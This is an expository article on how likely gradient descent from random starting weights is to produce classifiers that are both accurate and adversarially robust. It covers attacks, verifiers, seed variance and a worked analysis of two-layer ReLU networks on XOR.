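# How often gradient descent from random starting weights reaches networks that are both accurate and robust

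## What is being estimated: accuracy, robustness and chance over starting weights

A neural network classifier is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a label. The function has many adjustable numbers. Engineers draw starting values for them at random, then change them in small steps so that the network makes fewer errors on a collection of labelled examples. This works very well for recognising images.

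Someone with access to a network trained this way can often make it mislabel a photograph by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that this happens with high probability to state-of-the-art image classifiers, even on images they classified correctly before the change. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and call a network robust if small alterations do not change its answers.

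Other training methods produce much more robust networks than ordinary gradient descent does, so such networks exist for some tasks. The quantity to estimate is the probability that ordinary gradient descent, started from random weights, reaches one by chance. This probability depends heavily on what counts as accurate, what counts as robust and what exactly is random.

### The network and its training

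A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum z through a fixed nonlinear function. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer has one neuron per class and no ReLU, and the network's label is the class with the highest output. Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers.

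Training needs a measure of error, the loss L, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Gradient descent computes the gradient ∇L, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights and η for the step size. Training repeats this step many times, usually estimating the gradient from a small random batch of examples each time. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. Theorists often study gradient flow instead, the limit of infinitely small steps, because the mathematics is simpler.

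The update rule does not specify the starting weights. Random initialisation draws them from a fixed probability distribution, and three versions of it recur in the literature. LeCun initialisation draws each weight from a bell curve with mean zero and variance 1/n, where n is the number of inputs a neuron receives, so that the neuron's sum stays about the same size however many inputs it has. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) derived He initialisation for ReLU networks in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. It uses variance 2/n because the ReLU halves the mean square of the signal at each layer and the factor of two restores it. The neural-tangent scaling of Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, draws weights with variance 1 and divides each sum by √n. This gives the same kind of starting network as LeCun initialisation, but each weight has less effect during training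 when n is large.

### Perturbations, norms and the robustness radius

An adversarial perturbation of a correctly classified input x is a change δ, no larger than some limit ε, that makes the network misclassify x + δ. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) also requires x + δ to be a valid input, which for images means pixel values between 0 and 1.

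Whether a change is "no larger than ε" depends on how its size is measured, and two measures are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In high dimension, the two norms set very different limits. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values. If every value changes by 8/255, a usual ℓ∞ limit for this dataset, the ℓ2 length of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Calling a network "robust" therefore means very little unless both the norm and ε are given.

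The robustness radius of an input x is the distance from x to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses nearly the same quantity, the minimum adversarial distortion, which is the distance from x to the nearest input that the network gives a wrong label. The two are equal whenever the network classifies x correctly.

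Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation up to size ε. At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy, and it never rises as ε grows. Calling a whole network robust requires choosing a perturbation size and a minimum robust accuracy, for example at least 90% at ℓ∞ distance 0.1. A fragile network is accurate but falls below that minimum.

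The data can limit how accurate and robust any network can be. If two images with different labels lie no more than 2ε apart, the point halfway between them is within ε of both. A classifier can give that point only one label, so if it classifies both images correctly, it is not robust on at least one of them, whatever its weights. Where the classes lie further apart than 2ε, this limit does not apply, and any remaining fragility comes from the network and its training.

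### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training minimises the average loss on the examples as they are. Nothing in that objective refers to the neighbourhood of an example, only to the example itself. Adversarial training replaces each example with a bad neighbour of it. Mądry and colleagues write the objective as

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

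where y is the correct label. The inner part looks for the perturbation that raises the loss the most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that perturbed point.

The inner search uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels. PGD starts from x or a random point near it, takes a step that increases the loss, moves the result back to the nearest permitted point if it is outside the limit, and repeats. The perturbed images are then the training examples for the next update of the weights.

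Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) with models from standard training. The 98 models for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ distance 8/255 average 87.49% ordinary accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. For 41 of them, Bunzel found a published result for exactly the same architecture with standard training, and the adversarially trained models' ordinary accuracy is 7.92 percentage points lower on average. The most robust of the 98 reaches 93.6% ordinary and 75.28% robust accuracy, so a 95% threshold for "accurate" would exclude it.

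The probability being estimated is for standard training. Adversarial training is a useful comparison, and it shows that gradient descent can find fairly robust networks when the training objective includes robustness.

### Why attacks overstate robustness and verifiers understate it

Nobody can test every perturbation within distance ε, because there are infinitely many. Researchers instead estimate robustness in two ways, one that can overestimate it and one that can underestimate it.

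An attack such as PGD searches for a perturbation that makes the network mislabel an input. If it finds one, the network is not robust at that input, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on the altered image. If it fails, either no such perturbation exists or the search missed it. The share of inputs that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) similarly points out that a robustness figure from a fixed set of attacks gives no guarantee against other attacks.

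How loose the upper bound is depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though isolated points with higher loss might exist. Croce and Hein were less confident in how other researchers used PGD. They built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points.

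One cause they identified is that a network can be so confident in the right label that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of its decisions. Trained networks can differ in confidence, so a weak attack could make one random start seem to have led to a more robust network than another, when the network is only harder for that attack to fool.

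A verifier tries to prove that no permitted perturbation makes the network misclassify an input. Tjeng and colleagues distinguish two kinds. An incomplete verifier computes a region that contains every output the permitted inputs could produce, plus some they could not. If the correct label scores highest throughout that region, the input is certainly robust; otherwise, the result is inconclusive. A complete verifier uses the exact set of outputs. Theirs is complete and relies on the fact that a ReLU is either on or off. It assigns a 0-or-1 variable to each neuron that could be in either state, and a solver searches the combinations. Given enough time, it determines whether each input is robust, but the number of combinations can be enormous, and in practice the search has a time limit.

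So a verifier can return a proof, a counterexample or no answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the annual competition for these programs scores them. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The 2025 winner was α,β-CROWN.

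The share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because only proven cases count. Some studies report certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a verifier proves that the output does not change. This can include misclassified inputs, though for a network with 99% accuracy they add at most one percentage point. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that a loose verifier undercounts robust inputs, and that the count can also drop when the training method and the verifier rely on different bounds. On small networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified ℓ∞ radius from the incomplete verifiers was less than half the true radius.

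An attack gives an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and a proof gives a lower bound. The table shows three such pairs of bounds from Tjeng and colleagues, all for MNIST at ℓ∞ distance 0.1 and for networks with some form of robust training.

| Network | Counterexample found | Unresolved | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, adversarial training | 4.21% | 3.00% | 92.79% to 95.79% |
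| Same architecture, trained to lower a provable bound on the loss | 4.38% | none | 95.62% exactly |
| Fully connected, trained with a different provable bound | 14.36% | 16.45% | 69.19% to 85.64% |

The adversarially trained convolutional network would pass a threshold of 90% robust accuracy, fail one of 96%, and be impossible to classify at 95%. The first two networks have the same architecture, yet the verifier needed an average of 136 seconds per image for one and 3.5 for the other. The slower one had about 546 neurons that could be either on or off for inputs within the permitted distance, compared with 121 in the faster one. Certification therefore depends partly on how easy a network is to verify, and nothing in standard training makes networks easier to verify.

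Stronger attacks can tighten the upper bound on a network's robust accuracy. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) corrected three causes of failed attacks on networks trained to be provably robust. The corrections changed accuracy under attack by 0.58 to 1.61 points, and in one case brought it within 0.46 points of the proven lower bound.

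### The joint probability

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, has a convenient way to say what is random. Fix the data, the architecture, the optimiser and every other setting, and leave free only the seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. Each run of training then draws one network from a probability distribution, much as a throw of a die draws a number. The joint probability is the chance that the network so drawn is both accurate and robust, and it splits into two factors:

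P(accurate and robust) = P(accurate) × P(robust given accurate).

The split is useful because the evidence on the two factors differs greatly in quality. For P(accurate) it is excellent. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs each, and their test accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Nearly every run would count as accurate with a threshold of 94%, but hardly any would with a threshold of 95%. With standard training on familiar data, P(accurate) is therefore usually close to 1 or close to 0, depending on the threshold. Jordan estimates that the variance in true accuracy is about twenty times smaller than the variance in test accuracy, so most of the spread between runs comes from the finite size of the test set.

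The uncertainty is in P(robust given accurate), which can take any value from 0 to 1 depending on the choice of ε. At ε = 0, every accurate network is also robust, provided the accuracy and robustness thresholds are the same. When ε is large enough to turn any image into any other, no useful classifier is robust. Only the values in between are informative, and studies that choose different ones can report very different probabilities even if their results are consistent.

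The other choices matter as well:

- **Weight distribution and depth.** He and colleagues trained a 30-layer ReLU network successfully with variance 2/n, while the same network with variance 1/n stalled completely. At 22 layers both worked.
- **Architecture.** Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images, so some architectures may have plenty of accurate settings and no robust ones.
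- **Data.** The distance between classes limits the radius that any network can achieve.
- **Training length.** After 4 epochs instead of 64, the standard deviation of accuracy in Jordan's runs was 0.56 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 6.6 points instead of 1.4.
- **Norm.** The same network can pass under a customary ℓ2 limit and fail under a customary ℓ∞ limit.

In most training programs, the seed sets the starting weights, the order of the examples and any random alterations to them, so a count over seeds estimates a probability over all of these choices together. It estimates a probability over starting weights alone only when training uses the whole data set at every step and has no other randomness. Jordan reviews earlier attempts to separate the effects of these choices, and their results conflict. Some found that the starting weights matter more, another found that the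 data order does, and yet another found that flipping a single bit in the starting weights produces the full amount of variation between runs.

### Estimating it from repeated runs

Suppose we train the same architecture *N* times with different seeds, and *a* of the networks meet the accuracy threshold, and *r* of those also meet the robustness threshold. Then *a*/*N* estimates P(accurate), *r*/*a* estimates P(robust given accurate), and their product, *r*/*N*, estimates the probability that a network is both.

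Suppose a laboratory trains 100 networks, 98 of them are accurate, and 3 of those 98 are also robust. Then P(accurate) is about 0.98, P(robust given accurate) is about 3/98, or 0.031, and the joint probability is about 0.03. The joint estimate is rough because it rests on only 3 successes, and its exact 95% confidence interval is about 0.6% to 8.5%. The verifier can add further uncertainty. If it certified 3 of the accurate networks as meeting the robustness threshold, attacks showed that 90 did not meet it, and 5 remained unresolved, the joint estimate would be between 3% and 8% before allowing for sampling error.

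Studies with few runs often find no robust network at all, and it is tempting to read this as "it never happens". Suppose the true probability is p. The chance that ten independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^10. Values of p that make this smaller than 5% are hard to reconcile with ten failures, and the largest value that survives solves (1 − p)^10 = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

If none of 10 runs produces a robust network, the true probability that a run produces one could still be as high as about 26%, using a one-sided 95% bound. With 100 failures the bound falls to about 3%, and it takes 299 failures in a row to get below 1%. Verifying robustness takes so much computation that few laboratories test that many networks.

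The estimate also depends on which runs are counted. Some experiments train each network until it reaches a set accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, did this with ten MNIST networks, stopping at 99.4%. Every network in such a sample is accurate by construction, so the count estimates only P(robust given accurate).

### Counts, high-probability theorems and existence proofs

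A theorem can cover all starting weights at once, which no number of runs can do. In a typical theorem, if the data satisfy certain conditions and the network is wide enough, the trained network has a certain property with probability at least 1 − δ over random initialisation, where δ is a small failure probability unrelated to perturbations. Many such proofs work through implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to reach certain solutions among the many that fit the data. If the property is fragility and δ is tiny, the theorem bounds the joint probability of accuracy and robustness far more tightly than even ten thousand runs could.

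A high-probability theorem about robustness applies only to the kind of data and networks it describes, even if the probability is very near 1. Work by Jacot and colleagues on training in general, not robustness, illustrates such conditions. They prove that as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity, the neural tangent kernel, a matrix-valued function that governs the course of training, converges in probability to a fixed limit at the start and then stays constant. In that limit the individual weights hardly move from their starting values, which later work calls the lazy regime. The proof that the kernel stays constant assumes a smooth nonlinearity, which the ReLU is not, though they suspect that the assumption is unnecessary. The infinite-width result also does not by itself show how close a network of width 100 comes to the limit.

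Proving that an accurate and robust network exists does not show how often gradient descent finds one. Suppose a finite set of images falls into two classes, and any two images from different classes are more than 2ε apart. The regions within ε of each class do not overlap, so some continuous function equals 1 throughout one region and −1 throughout the other. A sufficiently large ReLU network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region arbitrarily closely, so some network classifies all these images correctly with a robustness radius of at least ε. This proof does not involve gradient descent, so it holds even if training has zero probability of reaching such weights.

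## XOR: how often training finds a correct network

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is a classification problem whose four inputs are the corners (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) of a square. A corner has label +1 if its two coordinates have the same sign and −1 if they differ. A network either gets all four corners right or has an accuracy of 75% or less, so P(accurate) is the chance that training ends in a correct network. For a small enough network, a short calculation gives this chance almost exactly.

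No linear classifier solves XOR. Such a classifier computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b from the coordinates x₁ and x₂ and returns its sign. The scores at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) should both be positive, and they add up to 2b because the other terms cancel, so b must be positive. The scores at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) should both be negative, but they also add up to 2b, so b must be negative, which is a contradiction. A linear classifier can get at most three corners right. A correct network therefore needs a hidden layer, meaning neurons between the input and the output.

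### A network with fixed output weights

Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, gave what they describe as the first proof that gradient descent converges on this problem. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and computes the score

N(x) = the sum over i = 1, …, k of [ max(0, wᵢ·x) − max(0, uᵢ·x) ],

where wᵢ and uᵢ are the neurons' weight vectors. The k neurons with weights wᵢ can only raise the score (call them positive neurons), and the k neurons with weights uᵢ can only lower it (negative neurons). The size k therefore counts neurons per class, and the network has 2k hidden neurons in total. It has no biases, and training changes only the first layer. The output weights stay at +1 and −1.

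The smallest network of this kind that can solve XOR has k = 2, or four hidden neurons. The corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are exactly opposite, so a neuron that is active at one is off at the other. A correct network therefore needs one positive neuron for each of them and, by the same reasoning, one negative neuron for each of the other two corners. A network whose weight vectors equal the four corners solves XOR, with scores of 2 at the first two corners and −2 at the other two.

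Brutzkus and Globerson train on the hinge loss, the sum over the four corners of max(0, 1 − yN(x)), where y is the correct label. A corner stops contributing to the loss once its score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Every step uses all four corners, so the starting weights are the only source of randomness. These weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of at most c/(16k^(3/2)), where c is a constant below 1/2. The step size η is at most c/k.

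### Why training never recovers a missed corner

Suppose that every positive neuron happens to start off at (1, 1). Only negative neurons can then affect the score there, so it is zero or below and the corner is misclassified. Gradient descent ought to correct this, but it cannot, and the reason is visible from a single positive neuron with weights w:

1. A corner changes w only if the neuron is active there, because the slope of the ReLU is zero wherever the neuron is off. The neuron is off at (1, 1), so the error at that corner has no effect on w.
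2. The neuron is active at the opposite corner, (−1, −1), which also has label +1. While the score there is below 1, each step adds η(−1, −1) to w, which lowers w·(1, 1) by 2η. The neuron moves further from being active at (1, 1).
3. The two remaining corners can also change w, but only in directions perpendicular to (1, 1), which leave w·(1, 1) as it was.

So w·(1, 1) never rises, and the neuron stays off at (1, 1) throughout training. This holds for every positive neuron, so the score at (1, 1) never becomes positive. The same argument applies to (−1, −1), and to the other two corners with negative neurons in place of positive ones. Brutzkus and Globerson show that, at the smallest size, training then ends in a local minimum where no neuron is active at the missed corner, the network outputs zero there, and no small change in the weights reduces the error.

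Because the bell curve is symmetric, each positive neuron is equally likely to start active at (1, 1) or at (−1, −1). With k = 2, both positive neurons start active at the same corner half the time, leaving the other corner without one. The same is true, independently, of the negative neurons and their two corners. All four corners therefore have an active neuron of their own class with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so training fails with probability at least 0.75, even though the network is large enough to represent the solution.

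For general k, all the positive neurons start at one corner with probability 2 × 2^(−k) = 2^(1−k), and so do all the negative ones. Hence

P(every corner starts with an active neuron of its own class) = (1 − 2^(1−k))².

This equals 0.25 for k = 2, 0.56 for k = 3, 0.77 for k = 4 and 0.996 for k = 10.

So far the formula is only an upper limit on the chance of success, since training from a good start might still fail. With starting weights this small, though, a good start is enough. While the score at (1, 1) is below 1, every step raises the contribution of a positive neuron active there by 2η. Negative neurons active at (1, 1) lower the score, but their starting activation is smaller than a single step, so the first correction turns each of them off at (1, 1) and on at the opposite corner. The next correction may turn such a neuron back on at (1, 1), but its contribution never exceeds about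 2η. The positive neuron's contribution keeps growing, so the score eventually reaches 1.

This argument works only if all the starting activations are small compared with the step size. Brutzkus and Globerson show that the probability that some are not small is at most √(2k)/(√π e^(8k)), which is about 1 in 8 million for k = 2, so for practical purposes the formula gives the success probability. They write out the proof that a good start leads to a correct network for k = 2, but the reasoning does not depend on k.

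Their theorem for larger networks covers only k > 16 and guarantees success with a probability of about 99.7%, whereas the formula gives more than 99.99% at k = 17. The guarantee is lower because their proof requires roughly k/2 suitable neurons at every corner, when one is enough.

The same reasoning gives the accuracy of the networks that fail. At k = 2, a quarter of all networks get all four corners right, half get three, and a quarter get two. Training is therefore most likely to produce a network with 75% accuracy, which a straight line can also achieve.

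### Random output weights

Brutzkus and Globerson fix the output weights so that equal numbers of neurons are positive and negative. In many networks the output weights are random too, which makes success less likely when there are few neurons. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (2022) treats a version of XOR in which each corner becomes a cloud of points in a high-dimensional space. With four hidden neurons, a correct arrangement needs two positive and two negative output weights, which random signs produce with probability 6/16 = 3/8. The two positive neurons must then go to different clouds, as must the two negative ones, which happens with probability 1/4, as before. The paper therefore predicts that 3/32 of runs, or about 9%, succeed, and the endpoints of 500 training runs matched this.

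*Polarity is all you need to learn and transfer faster* (2023) also counts signs, but asks whether a network could solve XOR without changing the sign of any weight. It defines a hidden neuron as compatible with XOR if the sign of its output weight equals the product of the signs of its two input weights. Four of the eight possible sign patterns are compatible, and they correspond to the four corners. A network with three different compatible neurons can solve the problem. If fair coin flips decide all the signs, the chance of having three is about 13% with four hidden neurons and 73% with ten. These figures are lower bounds, because fewer neurons can be enough if the output has a bias. For example,

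max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂) − 1

equals 1 at the two corners with label +1 and −1 at the others, using only two hidden neurons. Gradient descent can also change signs, so the count of initial signs may understate how often ordinary training succeeds.

### Success rates in repeated runs

The first version of *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) reports a direct count of how often training found a correct network, from 1,000 runs at each of five network sizes. The table shows these results alongside the formula for Brutzkus and Globerson's network, converted from k to the total number of hidden neurons.

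| Hidden neurons | Fixed output weights, from the formula | Share of 1,000 runs that found a correct boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% (too small) | 49.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 78.3% |
| 6 | 56% | 92.5% |
| 8 | 77% | 96.8% |
| 10 | 88% | 98.5% |
| 20 | 99.6% | not run |

With 1,000 runs, sampling error is about three percentage points either way at the smallest size and less than one at the largest, so the differences between sizes are real. The two columns describe different networks. Two hidden neurons can never solve XOR in Brutzkus and Globerson's design, but nearly half of the two-neuron runs succeeded, so the networks in those runs must be more flexible. The 25% figure is therefore not a general success rate for four neurons.

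Width has a similar effect in both columns, though. In the repeated runs, each extra pair of neurons divides the failure rate by 2.1 to 2.9. In the formula, each pair divides it by 1.7 at first and by nearly 2 later on. Failure becomes exponentially rarer as width increases, and a network several times larger than necessary almost always succeeds.

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* offers a general explanation for this, developed mostly on image data. A large, randomly initialised network contains many smaller subnetworks, and some happen to have starting weights that let them train well on their own. A wider network contains more subnetworks, so it is more likely to contain one that trains well. Brutzkus and Globerson's proof supports this explanation for XOR, but the network needs a suitable neuron at each of four corners, and extra neurons at one corner don't make up for a missing neuron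 at another.

An informal experiment with sigmoid neurons, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, gave a less favourable result. The experimenters trained a network with two hidden neurons 100 times. Most runs stopped at 75% accuracy, some at 50%, and only a few reached 100%. When they added a third hidden neuron, the first run succeeded. In 20 runs with three hidden neurons, about 70% of the networks had a hidden neuron that the experimenters could delete without changing any of the four answers, which fits the lottery explanation quite well.

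The experimenters suspected that the starting weights were poorly chosen, because the decision boundary of the 75% networks tended to stay in one corner of the square. They also could not explain why the larger network's loss remained between about 0.3 and 0.6 when its answers were already right. They mentioned vanishing sigmoid gradients and a bug in the code as possible causes.

In every fully correct two-neuron network, the two hidden neurons had the same roles in the same order. The researchers noticed this and attributed it to the small number of runs. Swapping the neurons gives an equally good network, so random initialisation should produce both orders equally often. With five correct networks, the chance that all five have the same order is only 1/16. Either there were very few successes or the starting weights were less random than intended, so the experiment is weak evidence for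 any particular success rate.

### When fitting the training data is not enough

In the four-corner problem, a network that fits the training data has solved the problem. Brutzkus and Globerson also study a larger problem where fitting the training data isn't always enough. Each input is a list of coordinate pairs, each pair is one of the four corners, and the label is +1 if at least one pair has matching signs. If every positive training example contains both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), a network can fit the training set by detecting only one of them, but it will then fail on new inputs that contain only the other.

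For these misleading training sets, they prove that a network with k = 2 fits the data but learns the wrong rule about 69% of the time. With k ≥ 120, gradient descent finds the exact rule about 99.5% of the time. Width again helps because more neurons cover more of the patterns at the start. In separate experiments with more varied training sets, they trained networks of each size 100 times. The training error reached zero in 62 runs with 4 hidden neurons, 79 with 6, 94 with 8 and all 100 with 20. Even among runs with zero training error, larger networks did better on new data.

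### XOR in high dimension

Realistic inputs have many coordinates that are irrelevant to the label, and a network must learn which ones matter. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) studies inputs with d coordinates, each +1 or −1 at random. The label is −x₁x₂, which is XOR of the first two coordinates with the two classes exchanged. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and training adjusts both layers together, using a fresh random batch of examples at each step.

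Glasgow proves that for large d the average loss on new inputs falls towards zero with probability 1 − d^(−ω(1)), so the chance of failure shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/d. The probability is over both the random examples and the starting weights. Low loss implies high accuracy here, since every misclassified input has a loss of at least 2 log 2, or about 1.39. The width must be between a certain power of log d and a certain power of d. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so it gives no success rate for, say, a network of width 100 on inputs with 50 coordinates.

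The proof follows training through two phases. At the start, the part of a neuron's weight vector that lies along the relevant coordinates is only about 1/√d of the whole. While the network's outputs are small, the neurons develop almost independently, and in many of them this part grows exponentially. After a number of steps proportional to log(d)/η, for each of the four XOR corners, at least a tenth of the neurons point strongly towards it. In the second phase, these neurons come to dominate because their input and output weights speed up each other's growth. As in two dimensions, success depends on having neurons for all four corners, which a wide network almost certainly has.

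This type of learning requires the weights to move far from their starting values. Glasgow's training needs a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors, while training in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move, needs a number proportional to d².

Glasgow's proof applies only to coordinates of +1 and −1, and she knew of no direct way to extend the second phase to inputs drawn from a bell curve. Such inputs are harder because many lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) proves that ordinary training of both layers also succeeds on these inputs, with high probability and a similar number of examples. The trained network classifies a random input correctly with overwhelming probability if the input is far enough from the boundary.

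The starting weights do not always decide the outcome. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, Meng, Zou and Cao (2023) divide each input into two patches, one carrying an XOR signal and the other random noise, and flip a small share p of the labels. Their convolutional network applies the same neurons to both patches and has m neurons per class, with fixed output weights as in Brutzkus and Globerson's design. If the dimension is large enough and several conditions on the training setup hold, the network fits all the training data, including the flipped labels, with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

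The test error depends on the ratio n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d), where n is the number of training examples, ‖μ‖ the strength of the signal, σ the size of the noise and d the dimension of a patch. When the ratio is above one constant, the test error is close to p, the lowest that any classifier can achieve with flipped labels. The error exceeds p by at least a fixed amount when the ratio is below another constant. Each outcome is almost certain in its range, so a wide network trained on weak signals fails from nearly every set of starting weights.

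This theorem requires a width proportional to log(n/δ). That agrees with the result for four corners, where the failure probability falls exponentially with width and reaching a failure probability of δ requires a k of about 2 + log₂(1/δ). For one failure in a million, k = 22 is enough.

Neither Glasgow nor Meng and colleagues address robustness. Their theorems bound the error on inputs drawn at random from the same source as the training data, but an adversary's inputs need not resemble those. Glasgow's inputs, for example, are all corners of a cube, so a small perturbation moves an input to a point the theorem does not cover. Even on the original square, a network can be correct at all four corners while its decision boundary passes very close to one of them.

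## XOR: how robust the correct networks are

A network solves XOR if its score has the right sign at four points. That leaves a lot of freedom in where the decision boundary runs between the points, and the boundary determines the robustness radius. One adjustable number is enough to show this. Consider

f(x) = |x₁ + x₂| − c|x₁ − x₂|, with c > 0.

Four ReLU neurons can compute this function because |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). The two positive neurons have weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the two negative neurons have weights c(1, −1) and c(−1, 1). The score is 2 at the corners with label +1 and −2c at the corners with label −1, so the network is 100% accurate for every positive c.

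### The radius as a function of c

Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees simplifies the geometry without changing any ℓ2 distances. Let s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and d = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The corners with label +1 are at s = ±√2, d = 0, and the corners with label −1 are at s = 0, d = ±√2. The decision boundary is |s| = c|d|, a pair of straight lines crossing at the centre of the square.

The distance from a point to the line s = cd is |s − cd|/√(1 + c²). This equals √2/√(1 + c²) for the corners with label +1 and √2·c/√(1 + c²) for the others, and by symmetry the second line is just as far away. The smallest robustness radius of the network is therefore

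√2 · min(1, c)/√(1 + c²).

| c | ℓ2 radius at corners with label +1 | ℓ2 radius at corners with label −1 | Smallest ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 1.39 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 1.41 | 0.10 |

Replacing c with 1/c swaps the two ℓ2 columns. At c = 1, the boundary is the two coordinate axes and the smallest radius is 1. No classifier can do better, because (1, 1) and (1, −1) have different labels and are 2 apart.

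If the required ℓ2 radius is 0.5, the network is robust only for c between 1/√7 and √7, or about 0.38 and 2.65. At c = 3 its accuracy is 100% but its robust accuracy is 50%, because an adversary can change the label of two of the four corners. The smallest ℓ∞ radius is min(c, 1/c), so a required ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 restricts c to between 0.5 and 2. A network with c = 2.3 therefore meets the 0.5 requirement in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞.

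### Which c training reaches

The hinge loss can be zero for both robust and fragile values of c. It is exactly zero for the network with c = 1 and scores of 1 and −1, and also for the network with c = 10 once all its scores are halved to 1 and −10. Gradient descent would stay at either network if it got there, so the outcome depends on the path that training takes.

For the network with fixed output weights, the proof by Brutzkus and Globerson describes this path in enough detail to work out c. A positive neuron that starts active at (1, 1) later has the weights

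w₀ + aη(1, 1) + α(−1, 1),

where w₀ is its very small starting value, a is the number of steps at which the score at (1, 1) was still below 1, and α is at most η in size. The neuron therefore grows towards its corner and stops growing once the score there reaches 1. The same happens at the other three corners. If the step size η is much smaller than 1/k, and the starting weights are smaller still, all four scores end close to 1 in size. The trained network is then approximately

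½|x₁ + x₂| − ½|x₁ − x₂|,

which has c = 1 and a smallest radius of 1.

Brutzkus and Globerson prove nothing about robustness, but their description of the weights implies that, with small enough steps, practically every correct network is also robust at any required radius below 1. The probability that a network is both correct and robust is then the same as the probability that it is correct, which rises from 25% with four hidden neurons to 99.6% with 20. With larger steps, the scores can overshoot 1 by different amounts, and c can be further from 1.

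### The smallest weights give c = 1

Many networks are trained with a logistic loss, which keeps falling as the scores grow and never reaches zero. Every corner therefore keeps contributing, so the argument above does not apply. A common theory, covered later with clustered data, is that training tends towards the smallest weights that keep every training point on the right side by a given margin. For XOR, we can calculate this network.

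A network without biases computes f(x) = Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x). The aim is to minimise the sum of squared weights in both layers while keeping yf(x) ≥ 1 at all four corners.

1. Doubling wⱼ and halving aⱼ leaves the function unchanged. The cheapest way to divide the size between them is to make |aⱼ| and ‖wⱼ‖ equal, which costs 2|aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖. It is therefore enough to minimise T, the sum of |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ over all neurons.
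2. Add up yf(x) over the four corners. Neuron j contributes aⱼ(|wⱼ·(1, 1)| − |wⱼ·(1, −1)|), which is at most √2|aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖. It reaches this maximum only if the neuron points directly at a corner of its own class.
3. The total over the four corners must be at least 4, so T is at least 4/√2 = 2√2.
4. A network with T = 2√2 must have every active neuron pointing at a corner of its own class, and yf(x) must be exactly 1 at each corner. Only one function satisfies this: ½|x₁ + x₂| − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

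So c = 1, and the network with the smallest weights is also the most robust one possible. The derivation holds for any width of at least four neurons, but it assumes that the network has no biases and that training finds the smallest weights.

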